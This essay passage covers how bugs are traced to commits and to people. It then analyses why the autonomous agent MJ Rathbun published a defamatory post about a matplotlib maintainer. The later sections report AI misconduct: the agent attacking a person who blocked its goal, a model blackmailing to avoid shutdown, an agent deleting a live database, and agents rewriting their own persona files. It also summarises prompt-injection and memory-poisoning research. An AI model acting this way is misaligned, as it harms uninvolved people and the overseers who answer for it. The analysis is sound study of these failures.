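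In 2024 Ana ran an automatic formatter over the whole project, which replaced tabs with spaces and so changed nearly every line. In 2026 Elif changed the file that rejected empty shipments so that it accepted them, because users wanted to save a draft before adding parcels. Opening an empty draft now crashes the library.

A user reports the crash. A naive agent takes the line number from the error message, runs git blame on it and posts this:

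> The crash comes from line 48 of `weights.py`, which @ana wrote in March 2024. She divided by the number of parcels without checking for zero. @ana needs to be more careful with edge cases.

Ana changed the spaces at the start of the line and nothing else. The agent has credited her with Ben's arithmetic and then called her careless because of it. The repository supports a different comment:

> Opening an empty draft crashes because `average_weight` divides by the number of parcels. The same test passes just before commit `d7a09c1`, which first allowed empty drafts, and fails after it. Returning zero for an empty shipment fixes the crash.

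This comment names nobody and is more useful to whoever fixes the bug. It also takes more work, because the agent has to run a test on two versions of the library.

Replacing Ana's name with someone else's wouldn't make the first comment fair. Ben's division was safe when he wrote it, and Chen approved code that worked. Elif may have had no reason to open `weights.py`. Some programmers would say Ben should have checked for zero anyway, but Git history can't settle a disagreement about good practice.

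### Looking past the most recent change

An agent can improve on plain `git blame` by adding the `-w` option, which ignores changes in spacing. Here that would lead to Ben, but it might not if the formatter had also split or reordered lines.

Projects can also keep a list of commits for blame to skip, usually in a file called `.git-blame-ignore-revs`. Chromium's `git hyper-blame` tool reads this file and looks past mass reformatting or renaming to the previous commit that touched the line. GitHub's blame page also skips the listed commits, but `git blame` does so only if someone passes it the file or changes a setting. A person reading GitHub's website may therefore see Ben's name on the line while an agent running `git blame` sees Ana's.

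Skipping a commit in `git blame` involves guesswork, because Git has to match each line to one in the older version. Barret Rhoden, who worked on the feature, warned in Git's history that a match "may still be incorrect".

Moving code causes similar trouble. If Ana had moved Ben's function into a new file, plain git blame would have put her name on all of it. The options `-M` and `-C` look for moved or copied lines by matching similar text, so they can miss a function that someone moved and tidied up in the same commit.

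Deleted code is even harder to attribute. According to an older edition of Git's manual, blame "doesn't tell you anything about lines which have been deleted or replaced". If Elif had removed a check for zero from Ben's function, plain git blame would still show Ana's name on the remaining lines and would not show Elif's.

### Names, dates and approvals

The other public records invite similar mistakes.

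| Record | What it shows | What an agent may infer | How that can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit log | Each commit's author, date and message | The author worked alone, at that time | Help from colleagues leaves no trace, and dates can be false |
| Author and committer fields | Who wrote a change and who applied it | Both people wrote the code | The committer may only have applied someone else's patch |
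| Merge record | The account that merged or closed a pull request | That person made the decision | The team may have decided, and one member pressed the button |
| Review record | The account that approved a change | The reviewer checked every line | Reviewers often check only the part they know |
| Profile page | What its owner typed, with some public activity | The person's current job, skills and opinions | Profiles go out of date, and much work happens elsewhere |
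| Contribution history | Public commits, reviews and issues | How much the person does, and how well | A count gives a typo fix the same weight as a month's work |

A commit's author and committer fields often differ for ordinary reasons. *pkg/bisect* (Mithra, 2019), a change to a tool for testing operating systems, lists one person as author on 23 October and another as committer on 4 November. An agent that reads only the committer field would credit the wrong person and date the work twelve days late. The fields also contain email addresses, which is apparently how the AI Village agent reached Rob Pike.

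Git doesn't check the author's name, so anyone can make a commit under someone else's. *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, by McCarthy and Cohen of the security company Wiz, lists backdated commits and frequently changed identities in commit emails among the signs of a malicious account. A cryptographic signature is better evidence because it ties a commit to whoever controlled the key, but it doesn't show who wrote the code. If Ben's coding assistant wrote the code and Ben committed it, the commit still names Ben as the author.

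Many projects also squash a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one. If Ben wrote the function and Ana corrected his tests in the same pull request, the squashed commit lists one of them as the author and the other only in a co-author line, if there is one. Squashing can also remove Ben's first draft from the main history. That draft may have checked for zero before a reviewer asked him to remove the check. An agent that reads only the main history would miss this, though the pull request discussion might show it.

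Missing records are poor evidence as well. McCarthy and Cohen point out that GitHub doesn't log every event publicly, some profiles are private, and code search covers only a project's default branch. People also delete things. If an agent finds no reviews by Chen of newcomers' code, it can't conclude that he ignores newcomers.

Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) explains that much of GitHub's API works without a login, including lists of whom a user follows and which projects they have starred. It also reports that since October 2025, Datadog has found more than 50 accounts created years earlier, left dormant and then used to collect data about organisations. An agent that treated an account's age as a sign of good character would prefer these accounts to a genuine newcomer's.

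### Tracing a bug from its fix

Software researchers have spent two decades trying to automate the search for the commit behind a bug. Their best-known method, SZZ, takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has four steps:

1. Start with a commit that fixes the bug.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or modified.
3. Run git blame on those lines in the version just before the fix.
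4. Report the resulting commits as the ones that introduced the bug.

*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) explains that SZZ assumes the lines a fix removes are the lines that caused the bug. In the parcel library, SZZ's answer therefore depends on how someone writes the fix. If Ben rewrites the division, SZZ reports Ana's formatting commit. If he only adds a check above the division, SZZ has no lines to trace and reports nothing. It can't find Elif's commit either way, because she changed a different file.

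*AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for the Linux kernel in which 17.47% of fixes delete or modify no lines and another 7.20% correct a bug that began in a different file. Git blame can't trace the origin of these bugs, nearly a quarter of the total, however carefully someone uses it.

Researchers score these methods by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported commits that introduced the bug. Recall is the share of bug-introducing commits that the method finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a method scores well only if both are high.

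In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) tested SZZ and several successors on 79 bugs in Java projects. Risse and Böhme used several datasets, including 200 fixes from the Linux kernel. Both teams checked results against the faulty commits that developers had identified when they fixed the bugs.

| Method | Bugs | Tested by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
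| SZZ (2005) | 200 in Linux | Risse and Böhme | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LLM4SZZ (2025) | 200 in Linux | Risse and Böhme | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent (2026) | 200 in Linux | Risse and Böhme | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SZZ (2005) | 79 in Java | Kondo and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Claude Code (2026) | 79 in Java | Kondo and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Claude Code (2026) | 67 of the 79, with corrected answers | Kondo and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

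On the Java bugs, SZZ reported 52 correct commits and 134 wrong ones. Its precision looks better on Linux partly because the teams calculate it differently. Kondo and colleagues pool all the reported commits, so a fix that touches many old lines counts for more, while Risse and Böhme calculate precision for each fix and then take the average. Even by the more favorable per-fix average, about half of what SZZ reports is wrong.

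Skipping formatting commits would spare Ana, but it doesn't solve the problem. AG-SZZ, a variant that ignores cosmetic changes, did slightly worse than the original SZZ on the Java bugs, with precision of 0.261 against 0.280 and recall of 0.595 against 0.658.

### What language models have changed

*LLM4SZZ* (2025) added a language model to rank suspicious statements and judge whether a candidate commit introduced the bug, but git blame still supplied the candidates. The larger gains came in 2026, when researchers let agents search the history themselves.

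Risse and Böhme's Simple-SZZ-Agent searches every earlier commit to the files that a fix changed, looking for short pieces of text from the fix or its message, typically about 21 characters long. When one Linux fix replaced a call to `fsleep()`, for example, the agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. It identified the commit that introduced the bug for 87 of 100 recent Linux fixes. In four of the 13 failures, the bug had started in a file that the fix didn't change, so the agent never received the right commit. Lyu and colleagues' AgentSZZ starts with git blame but can search the rest of the repository when blame doesn't find the source of the bug. Its F1 score was up to 27.2% higher than LLM4SZZ's.

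Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code a whole repository and the fix, without telling it how to search. Only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands were git blame. In about 80% of runs, it first looked through the history, then opened individual commits to see what they had changed. A run took 50 seconds and cost about 17 cents on average. Because this much better search is cheap, an operator has little reason to let an agent accuse someone based on git blame alone.

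The team then examined 22 bugs on which Claude Code had disagreed with the developers' answer at least once. Claude Code was wrong about six of them, and the developers' answer was wrong about seven. The other nine had no single clear answer. In four of those nine, as in the parcel crash, an earlier commit contained a hidden fault and a later one exposed it. For each of the four, the team ran the same test on several versions. It passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix.

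The score of 0.94 comes from a dataset that excludes those nine bugs. Excluding them makes sense in a test of search methods, but agents will encounter such bugs in real use, and naming one person is least fair in those cases. Even on the cleaned-up set, about one in sixteen of the commits that Claude Code reported was wrong. On the full set it was nearly one in four, though some of those errors were in the dataset itself.

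All these experiments also start from a finished fix. An agent replying to a new bug report often has only an error message, and Risse and Böhme leave open whether their method would work from that alone. The experiments test how well a method finds the commit that introduced a bug, and even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the commit's author had been careless.

### Bots that trace crashes to commits

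Linux developers have years of experience with automated tools that point to their commits. Since 2017, Google's syzbot has run random sequences of operations on the kernel until something crashes, then reported the crash to the developers' mailing lists. In March 2019, it also began looking for the commit that caused the crash.

Syzbot uses bisection to look for the commit that introduced a crash. It needs a reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash. Syzbot first checks that the reproducer still crashes the version where the bug appeared, then tries older releases one by one until it reaches one that doesn't crash. Next it tests a commit halfway between that release and the following one, discards the half that can't contain the commit that introduced the crash, and repeats. About 14 tests can search 10,000 commits this way.

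Bisection is much better evidence than git blame because it depends on whether the software crashes. But Google warns that a single wrong decision during the search gives a wrong result. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that syzbot tested 16 commits per bug on average. If each test were right 95% of the time (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, all 16 would be right only 44% of the time.

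Gu and colleagues checked 1,070 bugs and found that syzbot had identified the right commit for 34%, identified a wrong one for 41%, and given no result for the other 25%. Half of the failures began when a reproducer didn't trigger a bug that was present. Another 30% began when a different bug crashed the kernel and syzbot treated it as the one it was tracing.

In *syzbot bisection analysis*, Vyukov (2019) reviewed the first 118 bisection results and reported a success rate slightly above 50%. Syzbot traced one crash to a commit that changed only comments, which can't cause a crash. It traced another to Vyukov's own addition of a tool that makes operations fail on purpose, and the bug appeared only when that tool was running.

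In *Meerkat*, Bursey, Sendner and colleagues put syzbot's success rate at 35%. Their tool, which adapts the reproducer to older versions of the kernel, reached 58% on 150 bugs. They also found 13 bugs for which the wrong commit had been recorded as the cause. Some of those commits had only added the check that detected the bug. People who know the kernel well also make this mistake.

Developers put up with this error rate partly because the results help. Nogikh (2023), in *Syzbot*, reports that developers dealt with 39% of bugs within 45 days when the report included both a reproducer and a bisection result, 19% when it included only a reproducer, and 14% when it included neither. Some of the gap may arise because bugs that are easy to bisect are also easier to fix. Gu and colleagues have more direct evidence. Correct bisection results reached the person who eventually wrote the fix 70% of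 the time, while the crash report alone would have reached that person 40% of the time for the same bugs. Wrong results reached the eventual fixer only 25% of the time, so the email often went to somebody who couldn't help.

The mistakes also cause fairly little trouble. Vyukov wrote that wrong results were usually obvious, because the commit belonged to an unrelated part of the kernel. Syzbot attaches a log of every test, so a developer can see where the search went wrong. It keeps crashes without a reproducer off the main lists until people have screened them. It emails a commit's author because that person may know the code, and doesn't comment on their competence. A coding agent's mistakes may be harder to spot, since it can write a convincing explanation that blames the wrong commit.

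Nogikh lists developers' complaints that syzbot reports shallow problems and adds to the load on overloaded maintainers. One remedy he suggests is to test changes before they are merged. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe a system of this kind that reported 105 findings between August and early December 2025. Before a merge, the author is already discussing the change, so nobody has to look for a culprit years later.

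Intel's kernel test robot has long built new patches in many configurations and emailed the author when a build breaks. The email includes the compiler's error and the settings needed to repeat it. A broken build usually fails again for anyone who tries the same settings, so the author can check the report in minutes. The robot also reports slower performance, which is harder to confirm because timings vary from run to run.

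### Reviewing a failure without blame

Many software companies investigate failures without asking whose fault they were, because people who expect punishment for a mistake tend to hide it, which makes it harder to learn how it happened. In a blameless review, the team writes a timeline, asks why each step seemed sensible to the person who took it, and agrees on changes to tests, tools or procedures. Aviation and medicine had similar practices first, and companies such as Etsy and Google helped popularize them in software.

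In a blameless review of the parcel crash, reviewers would ask why nothing warned Elif that another file relied on the rule she was changing. They would probably add a test for empty shipments, and would mention Ana only if someone wondered why git blame had been so misleading.

An agent that has looked up one line has no basis for saying that a contributor is careless, and it would be saying so in a thread that the contributor's next employer can read. Some people object that the agent's silence lets careless colleagues off too lightly. A contributor who breaks the build every week is a real problem, and somebody has to raise it, but a maintainer can do that in private, after seeing many of the person's changes, and can listen to the reply.

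Blameless review still allows people to say which change caused a failure, and developers seem to find it natural to name the change and leave out the person. The 79 fix messages that Kondo and colleagues studied were included because they gave the faulty commit's ID. Only six contained a clue to the commit's author, and in one of those the developer was apologising for their own mistake. Linux has a standard line for identifying the faulty commit, which begins with `Fixes:` and gives the commit's ID and title. Anyone who needs the author's name can look it up from the ID.

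### A misleading list of true entries

An agent can get every attribution right and still mislead people by leaving things out. Suppose Chen, the reviewer from the parcel library, has handled 40 changes by other people that lacked tests, accepting 30 and sending back 10. Over the same years, he merged 20 of his own changes without tests. An agent whose change he has just sent back could list the 10 refusals beside his own 20 untested changes, omit the 30 he accepted, and call him a hypocrite.

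Every entry would be true and have a link to prove it, but the list would omit the 30 untested changes that Chen accepted from other people. Those were three-quarters of the untested changes he received from them, which makes him look rather lenient. A reader who checked every link would still not discover this, because the agent didn't list those changes.

A long record makes it easier for an agent to find a refusal and an exception that appear to contradict each other. With ten refusals and 20 exceptions, it can choose from 200 such pairs. If Chen works the same way for twice as long, both numbers double and there are 800 pairs, of which the agent needs only one that looks bad. So the maintainers who have done the most work are the easiest to portray as hypocrites, even if they are no less consistent than anyone else.

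The paired changes may not be comparable either. Chen's untested changes might date from before the project required tests, or they might only correct the documentation. In the matplotlib case, the agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy by comparing his merged speed-ups with its own rejected one, but the project had reserved the task the agent attempted for a beginner.

Maintainers sometimes treat people unevenly, and contributors need a way to show it. A fair check requires deciding in advance which changes count as similar, then including all of them, especially those that favour the maintainer. An agent could read all 60 of Chen's cases in a few minutes. It could also ask him why this change needs tests when some others didn't, since his reason may not be recorded in the repository.

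## Why an agent turns from the code to the person

After Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's pull request, the agent looked up his history and wrote about his character instead of asking him why. The agent's operator is best placed to explain this, but although the operator came forward in mid-February 2026, they stayed anonymous, so others have to decide how far to trust the explanation.

### The operator's account

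The operator, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. As a result, outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack, and probably no single provider has a full record of the agent's work.

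The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to set up cron reminders (scheduled tasks) for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions, finding repositories and responding to issues. The agent managed the schedule itself. The operator also told it to build a website and blog frequently, because reading the blog was easier than getting messages.

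The operator wrote little to the agent. A typical message was "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The denial includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is presumably missing, since the clauses on either side are denials. When the agent reported the bad reaction to its post, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes an apology to Shambaugh that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

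If the account is true, the attack could have appeared without anyone planning it. A scheduled check passed Shambaugh's closing comment to a language model. The operator had told the agent to answer comments without asking first, and had given it a blog to write for. But an agent with the same instructions could have written a post about how NumPy arranges numbers in memory, so something else must have led it to write about Shambaugh.

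### The persona file

OpenClaw stores an agent's persona in a file called SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the program adds this file to the model's instructions in normal sessions, so its wording can affect anything the agent writes.

The operator published Rathbun's file, and most of its lines closely resemble lines in OpenClaw's material. Some come from the default *SOUL.md*, which was already circulating on 29 January 2026, two days before Rathbun's GitHub account opened. Others match the "Molty prompt", a ready-made request in the personality guide that a user pastes into the agent to make it rewrite its SOUL.md in a blunter voice.

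| Rathbun's file | Closest line from OpenClaw | Where OpenClaw has it |
|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Default file |
| "Have strong opinions." | "You have opinions now. Strong ones." | Molty prompt |
| "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating." | "Charm over cruelty, but don't sugarcoat." | Molty prompt |
| "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" | None | |
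| "Champion Free Speech." | None | |
| "Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | "Private things stay private. Period." | Default file |
| No equivalent | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | Default file |
| "This file is yours to evolve." | The same line | Default file |

The guide was online in May 2026 but may not have been in February, when the attack happened. Still, the matches are too close to be a coincidence. The guide also corrects a file path that had turned into a web address, which suggests that people had already been sharing the prompt elsewhere.

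The missing line about asking first may matter more than any of the additions. The Molty prompt includes the instruction "Delete every rule that sounds corporate", and an agent could easily have decided that this line did. OpenClaw had a second safeguard in *AGENTS.md*, its default operating rules. The January 2026 version, from when the program was still called Clawdbot, required agents to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. Even if Rathbun's copy kept those rules, the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" conflicted with them.

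In July 2026, OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* still had the line about asking, but by November OpenClaw had replaced that line with an instruction to check before public actions "nobody asked for". Rathbun's operator had asked for frequent blog posts, so an agent could read the newer wording as permission for this post.

Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. He sees it as a plain-English description of the role a model should play, and he says the model played it. The file contains no jailbreak (a trick to get a model past its safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone.

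That isn't quite right, because the attack also broke the file's rules. The file told the agent not to be an asshole, to prefer charm to cruelty, and to be brief, but the post ran to 1,100 words. Some of the file's bluntest lines seem to concern the operator anyway, such as "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", which a private assistant might say to its owner. Rathbun's operator gave the agent a tone meant for private conversation and had it talk to strangers, though the guide warns users to make sure the tone suits public replies.

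The agent could also have edited SOUL.md, which is an ordinary text file in a folder it can write to. The default includes an instruction to update the file as the agent learns who it is. Suppose an agent reads an argument about censorship and adds a line about defending free speech. At the next session, OpenClaw loads that line as part of the agent's character, and the agent may have no memory of where it came from. The default also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the agent can still edit the file if it forgets to do so.

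### Whether anyone told it to

Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator directing or approving it. In that case, the operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have edited the file to be combative, and he thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an autonomous agent wrote the post or prompted it in an ordinary chat session.

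The 59 hours of continuous activity, with the post published 8 hours in, are strong evidence against a person typing everything. They help much less in choosing between the other two explanations, because a scheduled agent works through the night whether or not its operator has sent it a single message telling it to hit back. Shambaugh also looked for a pattern in the time of day, but much of the activity was in response to other people, so the result mostly reflected when American users were awake.

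The writing style has the same limitation. The agent's posts are full of bold type, headings and short lead-in questions. The operator's statement wanders, has spelling mistakes, and uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones. This is decent evidence that a model wrote the attack, but a model would have produced the same prose if the operator had asked for it.

The evidence on whether the agent acted on its own or at its operator's direction is mostly testimony. The operator denies involvement and has an obvious reason to. The agent wrote that corrective guidance came only after the incident, but Shambaugh notes that it also claimed to have deployed itself. He takes the apology and the absence of further attacks as signs that nobody was trolling, but an operator who had ordered the attack and then got scared might have behaved the same way. He also argues that the post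 staying up after the apology suggests no operator was around, but the operator says they told the agent to act more professionally.

Sceptics on Hacker News thought the operator's anonymity was important evidence. One argued that an operator who meant well would have taken responsibility, and would surely have claimed credit if the agent had behaved. Another commenter, who had seen internet mobs before, sympathized with anyone who hid from a hundred thousand angry strangers. A guilty operator and a merely careless one would both have had reason to hide, so the anonymity shouldn't much change how likely we think each explanation is.

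A reader named Évelyne, commenting on Shambaugh's post, thought the attack was too different from the rest of the agent's blog to be the agent's own work. She suspected that someone was role-playing through the agent and had taken the refusal personally. The tone did change, since the previous day's post was about a failed build. But the refusal had also changed the agent's circumstances, and a file containing the line "Don't stand down" has little effect until someone refuses the agent something.

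Shambaugh lists other reasons for doubt. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, which would have given a hoaxer a way to make money, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it. He also cites a study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That figure doesn't transfer well to matplotlib. People visit Moltbook to watch agents behave strangely, so humans have more reason to pose as bots there than on a beginner's task in a plotting library.

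Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. He's right, and the prompt and session logs would probably settle the matter. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this alone, but added that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. Shambaugh's 5% for a human impostor looks reasonable. His 75% for the agent acting alone and 20% for an operator prompting it depend on believing an anonymous person with a reason to lie. A reader who doesn't believe that person could fairly put the two much closer together.

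Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters little to anyone but safety researchers. In a Hacker News comment, he wrote that an attack with minimal prompting would be worse than one somebody had steered. The difference also matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because changing the persona file would not have stopped the post if an operator ordered it.

### A person in the way

If the agent did act alone, one explanation is that it had a goal and Shambaugh was blocking it. Anthropic tested something similar in its June 2025 study of agentic misalignment. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a model received a fictional scenario and the emails of an invented company, then faced a conflict of goals or its own replacement. In many cases the model acted against the company, sometimes by blackmail.

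*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account of how Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid a shutdown by threatening to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in other companies' models, but at the time knew of no case outside the laboratory.

Rathbun's post resembles the blackmail in that an agent used information about a person against him because he stood in its way. But blackmail depends on withholding a secret, and Rathbun published everything at once, drawing on public records. The fictional executive was also about to shut the model down, while Shambaugh had only turned away a small change to a plotting library. The post might have pressured him to reopen the request, but it offered him no bargain. Rathbun's plan to document future incidents is closer to another possibility Anthropic imagined,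 that agents might act preventively against someone who posed no immediate threat.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a situation closer to a pull request. One agent writes a scientific report that departs from the study's plan but claims to follow it, and another agent reviews it. Without outside pressure, the reviewer catches the problem and asks for a revision. The experiment then measures whether the writer can still win approval through persuasion, deception or coercion. Because the researchers give the writer the goal of getting the flawed draft approved, the experiment can measure how well an agent applies pressure, but not whether it would choose to do so after an ordinary refusal.

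A blocked goal can't be enough by itself to make an agent attack a maintainer. Maintainers regularly reject agents' pull requests, and nobody seems to have documented a second attack like the one on Shambaugh. However, many agents never read the maintainer's reply, whereas Rathbun went back to check because it ran on a schedule.

For newer models, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, offer a better test, because they start from incidents that people have reported. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline in two copies that differ only in the cause the report blames. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In one copy, the project's tests use the live database, and in the other they use a temporary one. The effect of the blamed cause on a given model is then

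τ = Pr(harm with the cause) − Pr(harm without it)

Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications of 96 incidents. Agents running five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. The attack on Shambaugh fits their definition of an incident, but these pooled rates don't measure how often an agent with Rathbun's instructions would attack a maintainer.

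Their results suggest a less dramatic explanation than retaliation. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those, the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard. When the researchers followed each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, the rate of harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Rathbun may likewise have treated a post about a named volunteer as an ordinary blog entry and missed the harm it could do. But its own notes used the words "target" and "counterattack", so it was at least writing as though it was in a fight.

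### A combative character

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested persona files directly in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md. One had the default file, and the other four had characters the researchers called Oracle, Explainer, Contrarian and Mirror.

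The researchers counted how often each agent used phrases such as "I disagree", "However" and "But". Contrarian used 32.7 per 100 sentences, and the default agent used 10.8. Mirror, a cooperative character, used 7.7, and Oracle, which seldom wrote more than a few words, used 3.2.

That is good evidence that a persona file changes how argumentative an agent sounds, but weaker evidence about attacks on people. The word "but" is not much of an insult, and Contrarian also hedged more than any other agent, whereas Rathbun's file included an instruction to stop hedging. Each character had only one agent, so some of the difference may be chance. Each session also began with an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which probably gave the files more influence than they would have had in the background.

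The choice of model also had an effect. Four agents running other models with the default persona file scored between 13.6% and 20.2%. The comparison with Gemini isn't exact, because their opening instruction didn't mention SOUL.md. Rathbun's operator kept switching models, which may have changed the agent's manner.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a 30-hour rerun of five Claude Code agents on a virtual island, without their SOUL.md and with a shorter system prompt, which showed no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. This doesn't contradict Wilson and colleagues, because Rathbun went wrong in how it talked to people, and a persona could affect that without changing which activities an agent chooses.

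*CONTRA* (2026) presents an automated search that an attacker could use to find persona, memory and other settings that lead an OpenClaw-style agent to misuse a skill. Such a search can show that a harmful configuration exists, but not how often an ordinary user would write one by accident. That matters here because Rathbun's file looks like the work of an ordinary user.

Wang and colleagues' method would suit this question well. A researcher could give an agent the matplotlib thread, a blog and Rathbun's schedule, then run it hundreds of times with the full SOUL.md and hundreds more with "Don't stand down" and the lines about being a god removed. If 6% of runs with those lines produced an attack and 1% without them did (invented figures), the lines would account for five percentage points. A third version could restore the rule about asking before acting externally, which might matter more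 than the agent's temper.

### Copying a familiar kind of post

Like mike_hearn, several other Hacker News commenters thought the agent had copied a human habit. One called it a "time-honored tradition" in open source to answer a rejected change with a long post accusing the maintainers of being hypocrites and oppressors. Another pointed out that much of the text used to train language models comes from Reddit.

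Training plausibly explains why an agent turns on the person. A model learns from enormous amounts of human writing what text is likely to come next. If its context includes a refusal, a blog to fill and the role of someone who never backs down, a call-out post is a likely continuation. These posts usually describe an injustice, a powerful gatekeeper and some proof of hypocrisy. They also need a motive for the gatekeeper, which might be why the agent made up Shambaugh's private thoughts when it had no way to know them.

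The only evidence that the agent was imitating its training text is resemblance, and no experiment here isolates imitation as the cause. Imitation also explains the form of the post better than the choice to write one, because the same training text includes plenty of contributors who let the matter drop, fixed their code or went elsewhere. The persona file may have determined which of these responses the agent copied, so the two explanations are compatible.

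One commenter went further and argued that the agent wasn't misaligned. The commenter reasoned that people value calling out hypocrisy and AI companies reinforce it in training, so the agent had only got its facts wrong, and the remedy is more accurate agents. Accuracy would have helped with more than the hypocrisy charge, because an agent that aimed for it would also have left out Shambaugh's motives, which it could only guess at.

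### Drift through the agent's own files

The operator doesn't know which model introduced or changed the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a statement quoted on Hacker News, the operator says the agent joined Moltbook early on and assumes this is where "some configuration drift occurred". If so, the agent picked up a combative attitude from other agents, wrote it into its own character and brought it to matplotlib.

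Wilson and colleagues cite Shambaugh's case as a documented example of such drift, and denied their own agents permission to edit SOUL.md because of it. But Shambaugh treats self-editing as only one of two possibilities. He asked for the file's history, which would show when each line appeared, and the operator has not produced it.

Most clues in the text of the agent's file suggest that a person shaped it. Shambaugh counts the lines that sound like AI as evidence that the agent edited the file itself, but many of them match the Molty prompt. If the operator pasted that prompt in, the agent did rewrite its file, but only because someone asked it to. The lines that don't come from OpenClaw include "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment", which contain mistakes that language models rarely make.

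The line "Don't stand down" has no spelling mistake to suggest that the operator wrote it. But in the copy of the file that Shambaugh published, its paragraph is the only one with curly apostrophes, which he also used to tell the operator's writing from the agent's. The apostrophes could be an accident of copying, or a model could have typed them, but they make it a little more likely that the operator wrote the line and forgot.

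Agents can also drift without editing anything. When a long session outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the software replaces older messages with a summary. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) uses the term "instruction amnesia" for cases where the summary omits a restriction and the agent, while still writing coherently, gradually moves away from the original task.

A summary of earlier messages could have dropped a restriction during Rathbun's 59-hour run. It would more easily have dropped something the operator said in passing than a rule in SOUL.md, because OpenClaw reloads that file each session. But none of the operator's known messages from before the attack contain a restriction.

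One Hacker News commenter had seen Claude Code wander in this way when it ran in a loop. When told to write software libraries, it ended up trying to publish them, and on a book project it moved on to writing marketing copy and letters to editors. The commenter then removed every password and access key from the set-up. The commenter gave no counts, but in both cases the agent went from making something to promoting it in public, as Rathbun did.

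### Instructions from somebody else

Some people write instructions into ordinary content, such as comments in a public thread, hoping that a model will follow them, a technique called prompt injection. Such an instruction could in principle tell an agent to attack a maintainer.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes close to showing this. Researchers posed as an agent's owner, invented an emergency involving a named person, and told the agent to spread defamatory claims about him. The agent emailed its full mailing list and other people. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension stopped it. Because this was a single case study with an explicit request, it shows that an agent can do such a thing, but not how often one would.

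Planted text can also outlast the session in which it arrives. In tests for *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), attackers got content into the persistent files of an OpenClaw agent with no special protection in 68% to 97% of attempts, depending on the set-up. A written rule telling the agent to guard those files cut this to between 0% and 17%, but it also cut the success rate of legitimate updates from 100% to 13% or less. A single successful attack could affect every later session, and the operator would see the agent's character change for no apparent reason.

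Scheduled agents may be especially exposed. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) is about content that enters an agent's memory unnoticed during background runs. The researchers gave their test agents persona files ranging from sceptical to reckless, and the boldest persona was to answer warnings with "Life's too short to play it safe!"

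Such attacks appear rare on GitHub. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments before passing the text to the model stopped all the attacks.

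More than half of the 43 targeted a maintainer's own agents. Rathbun was a visitor to matplotlib, so most attacks of this kind would not have been aimed at an agent like it. But the search covered only hidden text, and its records before June 2026 are incomplete, so it can't rule out a planted instruction in any particular thread.

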